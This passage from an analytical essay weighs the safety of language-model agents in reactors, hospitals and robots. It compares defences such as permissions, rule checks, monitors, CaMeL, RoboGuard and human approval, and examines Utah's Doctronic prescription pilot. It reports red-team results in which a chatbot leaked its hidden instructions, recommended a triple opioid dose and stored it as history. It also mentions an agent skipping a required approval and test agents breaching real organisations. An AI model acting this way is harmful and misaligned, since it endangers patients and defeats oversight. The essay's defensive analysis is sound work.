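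They also credit a hard-coded lock with keeping the success rate of attacks that tried to hide a pressure alarm below 15 per cent against these two models. The lock blocks forbidden actions whatever the agents decide. But half of those sessions ran without it, and recordings of the same type of attack succeeded in 7 of 18 sessions against Gemma. The plant could also have lost a safety function for some other reason, so these figures can't establish how well the lock worked.

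Of the 149 recorded attacks, 50 defeated at least one of the four models, but none defeated all four. Lee, Choi and colleagues infer that the models have different weaknesses and that a panel of them, each with a veto, might be safer than any one alone. If the models failed independently at their measured rates, about 55 attacks would defeat at least one model and practically none would defeat all four, which is close to the observed result. However, each model faced each recording only once. A single model run four times might also fail on different attacks each time, so the apparent differences between the models could be due to chance.

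The simulator works in text and doesn't reproduce the physics of a reactor, and fixed rules replace the human who approves serious actions. Some sessions began in the middle of an accident, and the main results don't include a failure rate without an attack, so the agents' own mistakes may account for some of the losses. A real reactor also has automatic protection that can shut it down without the operators. The percentages are evidence that people could mislead a team of AI operators, but they can't be used to estimate how often a real plant would have an accident.

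### The absence of reported harm

There appears to be no public record of anyone being hurt, or losing power or water, because someone manipulated a language model at a plant. In the nearest case, attackers used Claude and GPT models against a water utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico between December 2025 and February 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*. They broke into the utility's office systems and tried to reach the plant's controls. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that the security firm Dragos found no evidence that they reached the controls. The case supports the premise that someone will try to attack a waterworks, but it is not evidence about what would happen if the waterworks itself used a model that could be manipulated.

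There is also little research on the subject. *NRT-Bench* included forged messages from suppliers, but *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) found no earlier work that directly examined targeted injection attacks on industrial documents such as specifications.

The lack of reported harm is weak evidence of safety, mainly because so few plants seem to have given a language model any control. Suppose 20 plants had each given a model some control for a year without harm. Even if the true rate were 0.15 harms per plant per year, or about one per plant every seven years, there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing no harm (e^(−0.15 × 20)). The lack of reported harm is even weaker evidence of safety at plants that later give the model more authority.

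Plants may also fail to recognise harm caused by the model. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) thinks most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. If the 20 plants would recognise only one in five of the harms the model caused, their clean record would be compatible with 0.75 harms per plant per year. The agencies recommend logging the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity separate from any human user's. Without such a log, an investigator who finds that an operator lowered the chlorine target may be unable to tell whether the operator made a mistake or followed a manipulated recommendation.

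## Safeguards outside the model

Logs help investigators after an accident, but preventing one requires a safeguard that stops a bad output before it reaches the patient, the road or the pump. Most of the attack experiments in medicine and transport didn't include such safeguards, so their success rates don't show how well these safeguards work.

Suppose a hospital ward uses a language model to decide which patients need a painkiller. The model reads nurses' notes and patients' messages, then sends requests to a locked cabinet, which releases the drug for a nurse to take to the patient. Anyone who can write a note or send a message might manipulate the model. The hospital could add several existing kinds of safeguard.

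### Narrow permissions

Security engineers follow a principle called *least privilege*, which means giving a program only the permissions its job requires. The hospital could let the assistant's account request paracetamol and ibuprofen but not morphine. The cabinet's software would check which account sent each request and which drug it names, and refuse any request for morphine from the assistant's account. Because the software doesn't read the model's reasons, even an attacker who fools the model every time can't use it to get morphine.

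The drug cabinet itself has to enforce the limit, because an instruction that forbids the model to release morphine is a defence inside the model, and a planted note may overcome it.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a direct way to test permissions. The researchers inserted the harmful request themselves, as if an attacker already controlled the model, rather than waiting for an attack to fool it. They did this for 609 combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents do banking, travel and office work while attackers plant instructions in what the agents read. A hospital could run the same kind of test by sending a morphine request from the assistant's account to see whether the cabinet opens. The result would still hold if the hospital changed the model but kept the same permissions.

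Permissions only limit a system if each permitted act has a fixed effect. Some agents operate a computer as a person would, by looking at the screen and clicking. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues point out in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) that the same click could log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is under the pointer. If the ward assistant placed its requests by clicking through a nurse's software, permission to click would cover everything the nurse's login allows.

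Narrow permissions also make an agent less useful. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes a paper by 11 researchers from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft. They propose designs that prevent agents from doing arbitrary tasks, and they consider the added security worth the lost usefulness. A hospital can easily accept that loss if its assistant only requests painkillers, but not if it wants the assistant to handle whatever comes up on the ward.

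### Fixed rules and databases

A permitted drug can still be dangerous in the wrong amount. The hospital can therefore add software that checks every request against written rules and the patient's record. For paracetamol, one rule might be:

largest single dose = the smaller of 1 g and 15 mg × body weight in kg

Suppose the software limits each dose to 1 g or 15 mg per kg of body weight, whichever is lower. For a 70 kg patient, the weight-based figure is 1,050 mg, so the limit is 1 g. For a 40 kg patient, the limit is 600 mg. Other rules might require at least four hours between doses and cap the daily total at 4 g. These limits are illustrative, and real ones depend on more than weight. If someone persuades the model to request 5 g, the software rejects the request. If the model requests a normal dose an hour after the last one, the software finds the earlier dose in the record and rejects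 that request too.

As with chlorine, a dose within the limits can still be wrong in the circumstances. Such rules also can't detect an omission. If the model accepts a false note that a patient has already had her painkiller, it won't request a dose, and the software will have no request to check.

Rules about a whole plan can catch some omissions. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested such rules on an AI agent that investigates alerts about hacked computers. One rule required human approval before the agent cut a computer off from the network. Another required the agent to resolve or escalate every incident it opened. The agent writes its plan as a short program, and conventional software checks every path the program could take against the rules. If a path breaks a rule, the software sends the agent a description of the problem, and the agent writes a new plan.

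The researchers made seven unsafe versions of a safe plan, and the whole-plan check caught all seven. A simpler check that looked at one act at a time caught only one. They had chosen rules that the simpler check mostly couldn't express, so the comparison shows what whole-plan rules can add but not how often anyone needs them. In a further test, the user said time was short and told the agent to skip a required approval. The agent left the approval out of its plan, and the check caught the violation.

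This method needs a complete plan before the first step. It could check 22 of 28 existing security policies in advance, and the other six depended on facts available only while the plan is running. A ward assistant that responds to patients' messages through the night has no complete plan to check.

### A monitor with a simpler controller

Refusing a command can be dangerous when a machine is moving, since a drone that gets no commands may crash. The *Simplex* design addresses this with two controllers. A capable but untrusted controller normally runs the machine. The other is simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly and only does something basic, such as stopping the machine. A monitor reads the machine's sensors and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent an accident.

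Suppose a language model steers a delivery robot along a hospital corridor at 2 metres per second. The simple controller brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and the monitor takes 0.2 seconds to respond. The robot then needs this much room to stop:

stopping distance = speed × response time + speed² / (2 × braking) = 2 × 0.2 + 4 / 4 = 1.4 metres

If the monitor takes over when a person is just over 1.4 metres ahead, the robot stops in time, even if an attacker has told the model to run the person over. The guarantee holds only if the sensors detect the person, the person isn't walking towards the robot and the brakes work as expected. On a wet floor that halves the braking, the robot needs 2.4 metres to stop, so a monitor set for 1.4 metres takes over too late.

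The monitor also recognises only the hazards it measures. If it checks how close the robot is to people, it won't stop the robot from parking in front of a fire exit. After their work on RoboPAIR, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues developed RoboGuard, which addresses hazards that depend on the setting (*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, 2025). It resembles Simplex in replacing an unsafe plan with a safe one, but it checks the plan rather than the robot's speed and position.

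A designer writes general rules. In the tests, these were to respect privacy, avoid physically harming anyone and stay out of hazardous areas. The robot builds a map of the places and objects around it. A separate language model, which never receives the user's messages, reads the rules and the map and writes specific constraints, such as a ban on entering the area where a person is standing. Conventional software then compares the robot's plan with the constraints. If the plan breaks one, the software substitutes a plan that complies.

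The researchers tried to get a robot planner based on GPT-4o to carry out seven kinds of harmful task in simulation, including blocking an emergency exit and knocking a shelf onto someone.

| Attack | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared against the planner alone | 92.3% | 2.3% |
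| RoboPAIR, adapting to RoboGuard's responses | Not measured | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, with access to the map and RoboGuard's internal state | Not measured | 5.2% |

The robot still completed all the safe tasks. Adaptive attacks did only slightly better than prepared ones, although they have defeated many defences inside models. This is strong evidence for keeping the user's words away from the part of the system that decides what is safe. On a real Jackal robot, RoboGuard blocked every RoboPAIR attack, all of which succeeded without it. That test used only 35 harmful requests, and if RoboGuard's true failure rate were 8 per cent, it would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of blocking them all.

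Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan will always satisfy the constraints, but can't prove that the constraints are right. The failures in simulation came from missing or wrong constraints. In some scenarios, for example, the language model needed to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. When the researchers had the model write constraints without first working through the rules step by step, the attack success rate in one test rose from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent.

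RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. It can't protect a person the robot hasn't detected, and a misleading sign that corrupts the map could corrupt the constraints too. The researchers add that RoboGuard's way of writing constraints may not suit hazards that depend on how the robot moves. A delivery robot might therefore need RoboGuard to keep it away from the fire exit and a Simplex monitor to make it brake.

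### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

RoboGuard is designed to protect against malicious users. Google DeepMind designed CaMeL to stop indirect prompt injection from determining what a system does. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains CaMeL using the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

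1. A *privileged* model reads the user's request, but not the email, and writes a short program: fetch the email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder to that address.
2. Conventional software runs the program. To extract the address, it calls a *quarantined* model, which reads the email but can't use any tools.
3. The software labels the address as coming from the email. Anything the program later works out from the address gets the same label.
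4. Before the reminder goes out, a written policy checks the label. If the address isn't one the user trusts, the software asks the user or refuses.

If the email contains an order to forward the user's whole inbox to a stranger, the order has no effect because the model that writes the program never sees it. The attacker can still get the quarantined model to return a false address, which the label and policy are meant to catch.

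This protection reduces the number of tasks completed. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each with two different models. Without attacks, CaMeL completed 67 and 71 per cent of the tasks with the policies off, and 37.5 per cent with either model when they were on. Garby and colleagues were promoting a rival system, and 16 tasks is a small number, but a second group obtained the same banking figure. Nikolaou and colleagues, who built their whole-plan check as an addition to CaMeL, ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5 on all 97 AgentDojo tasks, again without attacks. "Blocked" and "wrong plan" in the table count only the tasks on which CaMeL and their check had the same outcome.

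| Kind of task | Tasks | Completed with CaMeL | Blocked | Wrong plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 16 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Workplace chat (Slack) | 21 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Travel | 20 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Email, calendar and files | 40 | 28 | 5 | 5 |
| All | 97 | 49 | 17 | 22 |

CaMeL completed about half the tasks. Its security measures don't account for all the failures, because the model often wrote a plan that wouldn't have done what the user wanted, especially for travel. A better model would probably write fewer such plans, but the policies would still forbid just as many tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an undefended agent's, but the banking results contradict this, at least when the policies are on.

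In the attack runs by Garby and colleagues, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded with the policies off, and none of 588 succeeded with them on. These results suggest that the separation between the two models stopped nearly everything in this fixed set of attacks. The policies stopped the rest but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. An adaptive attacker would concentrate on attacks that get past the separation, so the policies are probably more valuable than these results indicate.

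The policies block so many tasks because people often want an assistant to act on what a document says. One of the banking tasks is to read a file and make the payment it describes. If an attacker replaces the file with a false bill, the user's task and the attack require the same steps. Garby and colleagues' own system resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks, and both successful attacks were of this kind. Forbidding any payment based on a file would have prevented both, but it would also have blocked the user's task.

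The ward assistant has the same problem with every request, because its job is to act on the notes. The policy blocks the painkillers if the hospital treats the notes as untrusted, but doesn't stop the assistant from acting on a false note if the hospital trusts them.

The separation is harder still to maintain when an agent works through a screen, because the privileged model has to plan without seeing it. Foerster and colleagues had the model write out alternatives in advance, such as what to do if a cookie banner appears. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than 4 in AgentDojo. The agent kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models without the separation. An attacker could not add a step to the plan, but could show a fake cookie banner so that the agent took an existing branch and clicked through to a malicious site. Foerster and colleagues left out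 CaMeL's policies, which are hard to write for clicks.

### A second model that watches the first

The hospital could instead have another language model review each action the assistant proposes, as in Ying and colleagues' AgentVisor. The reviewing model receives the assistant's rules, the user's request, a summary of earlier steps and the proposed action, but not the documents in which an attacker might have planted instructions. It checks whether the action fits the assistant's role and serves the user's request, and whether details such as the recipient match. If it rejects the action, it gives a reason, and the assistant tries once more.

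In Ying and colleagues' tests, this cut the average attack success rate to 0.65 per cent and reduced task completion by only 1.45 per cent. That is a much smaller loss than CaMeL's, but the evidence for the protection is weaker because the attacks did not adapt to the reviewer. The agent's second attempt also goes ahead without another review, so an attacker who could get the agent to repeat the harmful act would succeed. The reviewer is also a language model, so nobody can guarantee its decisions. Willison objects that stopping 99 per cent of attacks is a failing grade in security, because the attacker will look for the other 1 per cent, but a reviewer that catches 99 per cent of a model's ordinary mistakes would still be well worth having.

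A second model that reviews the first adds less protection if it makes the same mistakes. Suppose 10 per cent of attacks fool the assistant and 10 per cent fool the reviewer when each is tested separately. If the two fail independently, 1 per cent of attacks get past both, but if half the attacks that fool the assistant also fool the reviewer, 5 per cent get past both.

This happened in the medical teams that Sakib and colleagues tested, where every agent read the same record. In one team based on Llama, most agents agreed on a wrong answer in about one in five records without an attack, and in almost two thirds after someone added a false passage. The material a reviewer reads can therefore matter more than the number of reviewers. When the researchers let the checker in their own defence use the whole record as evidence, including the suspicious note, a fake expert consensus succeeded in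 33 to 40 per cent of cases instead of 10 per cent.

### Human approval

A person can notice things that aren't in any record, such as a patient who looks much thinner than the weight in her file suggests, so the hospital could have a nurse approve each request before the cabinet opens. This protects patients only if the nurse would reject a bad request, and people often show *automation bias*, the tendency to go along with an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Black Box Warning* attributes this bias to people's preference for the option that takes the least mental effort.

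*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured how AI suggestions affect radiologists' judgment. Twenty-seven radiologists each graded 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen the grades themselves. They made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

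| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong, although the image was in front of them. This comparison doesn't include grades given without advice, so part of the gap in accuracy between correct and wrong suggestions may exist because the correct ones helped. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports another experiment in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were with no advice.

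Both were simulations, and Dratsch and colleagues' suggestions were wrong 30 per cent of the time, which would be a very poor record for a real product. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's rhythm) that machines had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10 per cent led to unnecessary drugs. A language model can also generate confident arguments for its suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that this worsens automation bias, but found no study that had tested it directly.

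Time pressure adds to the problem. If a nurse gets 120 requests in a shift and spends 30 seconds on each, reviewing them takes an hour. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, she will see one about every eight shifts, and a nurse who approves everything without looking will be right 99.9 per cent of the time. Willison warns that people who constantly have to approve things start saying yes to everything. He cites the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged, as an example of how tiredness can affect even careful people.

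Asking the model to explain itself doesn't reliably help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer more when a recommendation is harder to check. An attacker who controls the model also controls its explanation, so the nurse should see the drug, the dose and the relevant part of the record directly from the hospital's software, rather than the model's summary. Requiring approval only for a few unusual requests would give her more time for each. The hospital could also test the approval step by occasionally inserting a wrong request and counting how many nurses reject it, provided the cabinet doesn't release the drug.

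### Failures that survive

The hospital could install every one of these safeguards and still harm a patient. Suppose a woman's kidneys are failing, but her blood test results haven't come back. Someone persuades the assistant to request ibuprofen, which can damage her kidneys further. The assistant has permission to request ibuprofen, and the dose is within the limits. A reviewing model and the nurse would both see a routine request for a common painkiller for a patient in pain, because the information that her kidneys are failing isn't available to any of the checks.

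False information can have the same effect. If someone changes a patient's recorded weight from 40 kg to 70 kg, the paracetamol rule allows 1 g instead of 600 mg. The rule worked correctly on a false number, so adding more rules that use the same record won't help. The hospital needs a separate source, such as a scale built into the bed, just as the waterworks needed a separate chlorine sensor.

A monitor may also miss the same dangers as the model it checks, even when it doesn't read the attacker's words. In the RoboGuard tests, GPT-4o both planned the robot's actions and wrote the safety constraints. Shielding the copy that wrote the constraints from the user's messages protected it from persuasion, but would not help with a danger that GPT-4o doesn't recognise, such as an unusual object that someone could use as a weapon. A different model might recognise the danger, although two models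 trained on similar text may miss the same things.

People can also set a safeguard's limits wrongly. If a technician enters 10 g instead of 1 g as the largest dose of paracetamol, the software will approve dangerous doses and record that they passed. The safeguard's code can contain mistakes too. Garby and colleagues found that when CaMeL's software inserted untrusted text into longer text, it wrongly treated the result as trusted. Developers have also found that their test environments were less isolated than they believed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported, and OpenAI's incident report of August 2026 covered test agents that had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. An organisation can find some of these mistakes by regularly sending requests that its safeguards should reject.

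### The worst permitted act

The reply to the argument for disqualification succeeds when the worst act the model's permissions allow would be tolerable even if an attacker had complete control of the model. In the chain of factors, this assumes that someone always tries and always succeeds, so there is no need to measure the attack success rate, which is difficult to do.

To apply the condition, the deploying organisation lists everything the system can do, including doing nothing and repeating an act as often as the limits allow. An act that is harmless once may be serious if an attacker makes the system do it to every patient on the same night. The list also includes anything the system can write to a patient, because people act on advice. The organisation can count on a safeguard only if it would still work if the model were under hostile control. A maximum dose set in the cabinet's software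 meets that standard, but a reviewing model or a tired nurse may not.

As described, the ward assistant fails the condition, because an attacker could make it give ibuprofen to the woman with failing kidneys. Suppose the hospital redesigns it so that a doctor examines each patient and enters an order, such as 600 mg of paracetamol no more than every six hours for two days. The cabinet enforces the order, and the model may only choose when to request a dose. It sends no messages to patients. An attacker in full control of the model could make it request every dose the doctor allowed, or none. The doctor has already judged the first outcome safe. In the second, the patient is in pain until she presses a call button that goes straight to a nurse. Both outcomes are tolerable, so the redesigned assistant meets the condition. The doctor could still make a mistake or the cabinet could break, but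 those risks exist without the model. A button and a timer would do much the same job, so the hospital might reasonably ask whether the model is still worth having.

Open-ended diagnosis can't meet the condition. A person describes their symptoms, and the system tells them what is probably wrong and what to do. If an attacker controls the model, it can tell someone having a heart attack that they have indigestion and should go to bed. The harm comes from the answer itself, and blocking that answer would also withhold it from the many people who do have indigestion. Software that displayed the emergency number whenever a message mentioned chest pain would miss some heart attacks, because people describe them in too many ways for a list to cover. If a doctor reviewed every answer, the patient's safety would depend on the doctor's resistance to automation bias.

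Human doctors don't meet the condition either, since a bribed or deceived doctor can kill a patient, and hospitals still employ doctors. But two differences justify a stricter standard for the model. An attack that works on one copy of a model may work on every hospital's copy at once, whereas a trick that works on one doctor may not work on the next. Doctors also have licences to lose. A diagnostic system that fails the condition might still save more people than it injures, but its supporters would have to show this with evidence about how often attacks happen and succeed, because they can't rely on limits on what the system can do.

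## Utah's prescription renewal pilot

Doctronic, a New York company, runs an AI system in Utah that can renew prescriptions, and both sides of the dispute cite it. Critics point out that researchers got Doctronic's chatbot to recommend three times the standard dose of an opioid. Defenders answer that the renewal system can't change a dose. Both claims may be true, so the question is how much the chatbot's failure implies about the renewal system.

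### The agreement

A 2024 law lets Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the AI office) and the regulator of a profession suspend a rule for one company for a limited time. For Doctronic, they suspended the rule that only a licensed professional may authorise a prescription renewal. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot on 6 January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), but the service had gone live in December, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*. The terms are in the AI office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 for 12 months, although its title still calls it a draft.

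A request for a renewal goes through five steps:

1. The patient opens an account and proves their identity through an outside service.
2. The patient sends a photo of the label or pill bottle, and image recognition software reads the name, drug and dose.
3. The system looks the patient up in Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it sends the case to a physician.
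4. The chatbot asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, symptoms, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
5. The AI approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. Approved renewals go to the pharmacy marked as AI-generated, and the pharmacist can refer them to a Doctronic physician.

The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid. The agreement lists 192 drugs, from vitamin E to blood thinners such as apixaban. The state later removed butalbital, a headache drug, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, leaving the 190 that most accounts mention.

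Physician review becomes lighter in three phases.

| Phase | Patients, in the signed agreement | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10% of renewals, checked monthly |

The signed agreement set the first phase at 250 patients in total, although some accounts describe it as 250 renewals *for each drug class*. Those 250 patients could have included hardly anyone taking a blood thinner. The state has since changed the requirement so that each group of drugs needs 250 filled prescriptions and the office's approval before it can move to Phase Two, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. If the groups match the nine classes on the drug list, physicians will review at least 2,250 prescriptions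 in advance, although even 250 good results per group could miss a rare error.

The agreement has two gaps that matter for manipulation. It lists several performance measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no pass marks, and none of the measures covers attempts to mislead the system. It also bars Doctronic from renewing drugs that aren't on the list, but it doesn't specify whether ordinary software or the model itself enforces this, and only ordinary software would be an external safeguard.

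### What Mindgard obtained

Mindgard, a British company that sells AI security testing, examined Doctronic's public chatbot three days after the state's announcement. The chatbot gives health advice to anyone and can refer users to a physician for a video visit. Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* reports that the chatbot disclosed about sixty pages of its hidden instructions and accepted false medical guidance. The chatbot also repeated false claims about Covid vaccines, recommended methamphetamine for social withdrawal and explained how to make the drug.

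The researchers also posed as a patient with back pain and asked to see a physician. The chatbot wrote the physician a note recommending the opioid OxyContin at three times the standard dose. Doctronic stored the note and supplied it to the chatbot as medical history in later conversations, so the false dose reappeared without further manipulation.

Mindgard had a commercial reason to look for dramatic failures, and it doesn't report how many of its attempts didn't work. Its results show that manipulation could make the chatbot go badly wrong, but not how often. The researchers didn't request prescriptions or take part in real consultations. They sent Doctronic their findings on 23 January. Mindgard says Doctronic's support desk closed the report twice, the second time after Mindgard had objected that the problem remained. Mindgard published its findings in March.

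### The reply from Doctronic and the state

Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told MedCity News that the renewal system is "structurally different" from the chatbot Mindgard tested. He said it takes drug information from the patient's medical records, can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed, and checks doses against outside databases. Cases with unusual behaviour go to a physician. He thinks the renewal system would have rejected Mindgard's prompts.

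The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy largely agreed, concluding in an update about three months after launch, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that the safeguards "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users". Typical users don't try to manipulate the system, so this conclusion doesn't cover the people Mindgard was imitating. The office also wrote that hard stops prevent the unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances, which would guard against both typical and manipulative use.

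Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, answered that his company could not "prove or disprove" that a separate system exists. The claim therefore rests on statements by Doctronic and the state. The agreement supports much of it, since it limits the AI to renewals and forbids changes to treatment. But it doesn't fully support Pavelle's point about medical records, because the process starts with a photo the patient provides. The next check uses Surescripts, which the AI office describes as a fill record, not a clinical one. It can show that a pharmacy dispensed a drug, but it may not show that a specialist has since told the patient to stop taking it.

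### How far the test reached along the chain

The next table sets out what is publicly known about each link between a manipulation attempt and an injury.

| Link | Public chatbot | Renewal system |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tries to manipulate it | Mindgard did | No published attempt |
| The model gives in | Yes | Not tested |
| The output gets past the checks | A false dose reached the note for a physician, but nobody requested a prescription | Not tested |
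| Someone is injured | No patient was involved | No serious incident reported in the first three months |

If Doctronic's limits held, even someone with complete control of the model in the renewal system couldn't get OxyContin, which isn't on the list, or triple the dose of anything else. In that case, Pavelle is right that the most alarming of Mindgard's results could not have become a prescription.

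However, they could still get a renewal for a drug the patient should stop taking. For example, a man on apixaban might have started to bruise easily, which can be a sign of dangerous bleeding. The name, drug and dose on his request are correct, and Surescripts has no record of his bruises, so only the questions in the fourth step could reveal the problem. If the model disregards his answer, he could get another 90 days of the drug unless the pharmacist notices a problem with what looks like a routine renewal.

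This doesn't require an attacker. The man may mention the bruises but insist that they come from gardening, and a sycophantic model may accept his explanation. He could also hide the bruises, but that would work on a human doctor too. In its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy points out that doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill of some drugs without asking the prescriber. A fair assessment would therefore compare the pilot with ordinary renewals, not with a careful examination.

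The same memo proposes a safeguard for blood thinner renewals. Before each renewal, the system would ask about bleeding, recent procedures and certain other drugs, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. If ordinary software asked the questions and acted on the answers, nobody could talk the model out of escalating. The memo doesn't require that, so Doctronic could comply by having the model ask the questions and interpret the replies.

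### The note for the physician

Doctronic's defence of the renewal system doesn't cover the note that Mindgard obtained. Pavelle is right that text from the public chatbot can't authorise a prescription, but a physician who reads the note might authorise one, especially given automation bias.

The note could mislead a physician more easily than the patient could. A patient who asks for a triple dose of an opioid arouses suspicion, but in the note the dose appears as the AI's recommendation. According to Mindgard, Doctronic's instructions describe physicians as available within 10 to 15 minutes of booking, which leaves little time to question the recommendation. Doctronic also advertises that its treatment plans match those of clinicians 99.2 per cent of the time. The figure comes from a study of 500 ordinary urgent care visits, and Doctronic's two co-chief executives are among its authors.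 It doesn't cover manipulated notes, but a physician who has heard it may be less likely to doubt one.

Mindgard did not test whether any physician would follow the note. OxyContin is probably a poor guide to that, because the dose is conspicuous and, as Mindgard acknowledges, American doctors can't prescribe it without seeing the patient in person. A false recommendation about a common blood pressure drug would be less dangerous per patient but much easier to miss.

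Pavelle told MedCity News that Mindgard's manipulation happened in a single session and did not change the system for other users. This is compatible with Mindgard's finding that the false dose returned in the same user's later sessions. That user and anyone who shares the account are at risk. It is unclear from the agreement and Pavelle's reply whether the renewal system reads notes that the public chatbot has stored. If it does, false information from a public conversation could reach the renewal system without anyone attacking it directly.

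### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on licensing physicians, learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April 2026 it asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter that 11 of its 14 members signed (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because a physician has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and make sure the drug still works. They warned that patients who skip this assessment may stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years, but they didn't mention manipulation.

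The state refused the next day. Officials wrote in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal in Phase One. They also criticised the board for acting outside a public meeting and reminded members that their role is advisory.

A physician could still stop a bad renewal in Phase One, which is a good reason not to suspend the pilot at once. But this does not address the board's worry about Phase Three, when most renewals would reach the pharmacy without a physician seeing them. If the system issued ten manipulated renewals in a month, a random check of 5 per cent of renewals would miss all ten about 60 per cent of the time, and a check of 10 per cent would miss them all about 35 per cent of the time. Even if the sample included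 one, the patient might already have taken the drug by the time a physician saw the renewal.

The AI office later accepted some of the clinical criticism. Its May memo recommended removing flecainide from the drug list and proposed regular physician visits for patients on blood thinners or long-term prednisone. But the memo's reasoning is inconsistent. The office decided against requiring full medical records partly because the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet it asked for current laboratory results before the system releases apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which are all on the list. It also conceded that missing information matters most in chronic disease care, which is the work it had given to Doctronic.

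The board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the AI office and reviews new proposals.

### Five months of results

The state then published figures from the pilot's first five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and escalated the other 28 per cent to a physician. Applied to 1,000 requests, the percentages come to roughly these numbers:

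| What the AI did | What the physician concluded | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed (91%) | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information, such as laboratory results (9%) | 65 |
| Escalated | Agreed that this was appropriate (69%) | 193 |
| Escalated | Thought the AI was too cautious (31%) | 87 |

The 65 disagreements can't be counted as injuries, because a physician who waited for a blood test may have approved the renewal afterwards, and in the pilot's early reports Doctronic rated none of the disagreements as worse than a minor-to-moderate risk. In Phase Three, however, those 65 renewals would go straight to the pharmacy, and the monthly check would cover only about three to seven of them. The AI office requires at least 95 per cent agreement before it relaxes physician review in its later pilots that start new treatments. That standard doesn't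 apply to renewals, but Doctronic's 91 per cent would fall short of it.

These results are useful evidence about ordinary errors but provide very little evidence about manipulation. If none of the patients tried to mislead the system, its agreement with physicians would be the same whether it was easy or impossible to manipulate. A few successful attempts would barely change the figure. If one recommended renewal in 1,000 resulted from manipulation and physicians rejected every one, agreement would fall from 91 to 90.9 per cent.

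The physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so successful manipulation might even count as agreement. If a manipulated conversation left out the man's bruises, the physician would see a stable patient on a familiar drug and would probably approve the renewal. According to MedCity News, the reviewers are also Doctronic employees, so the company has some influence over the people who check it. The AI office says it verifies the key figures.

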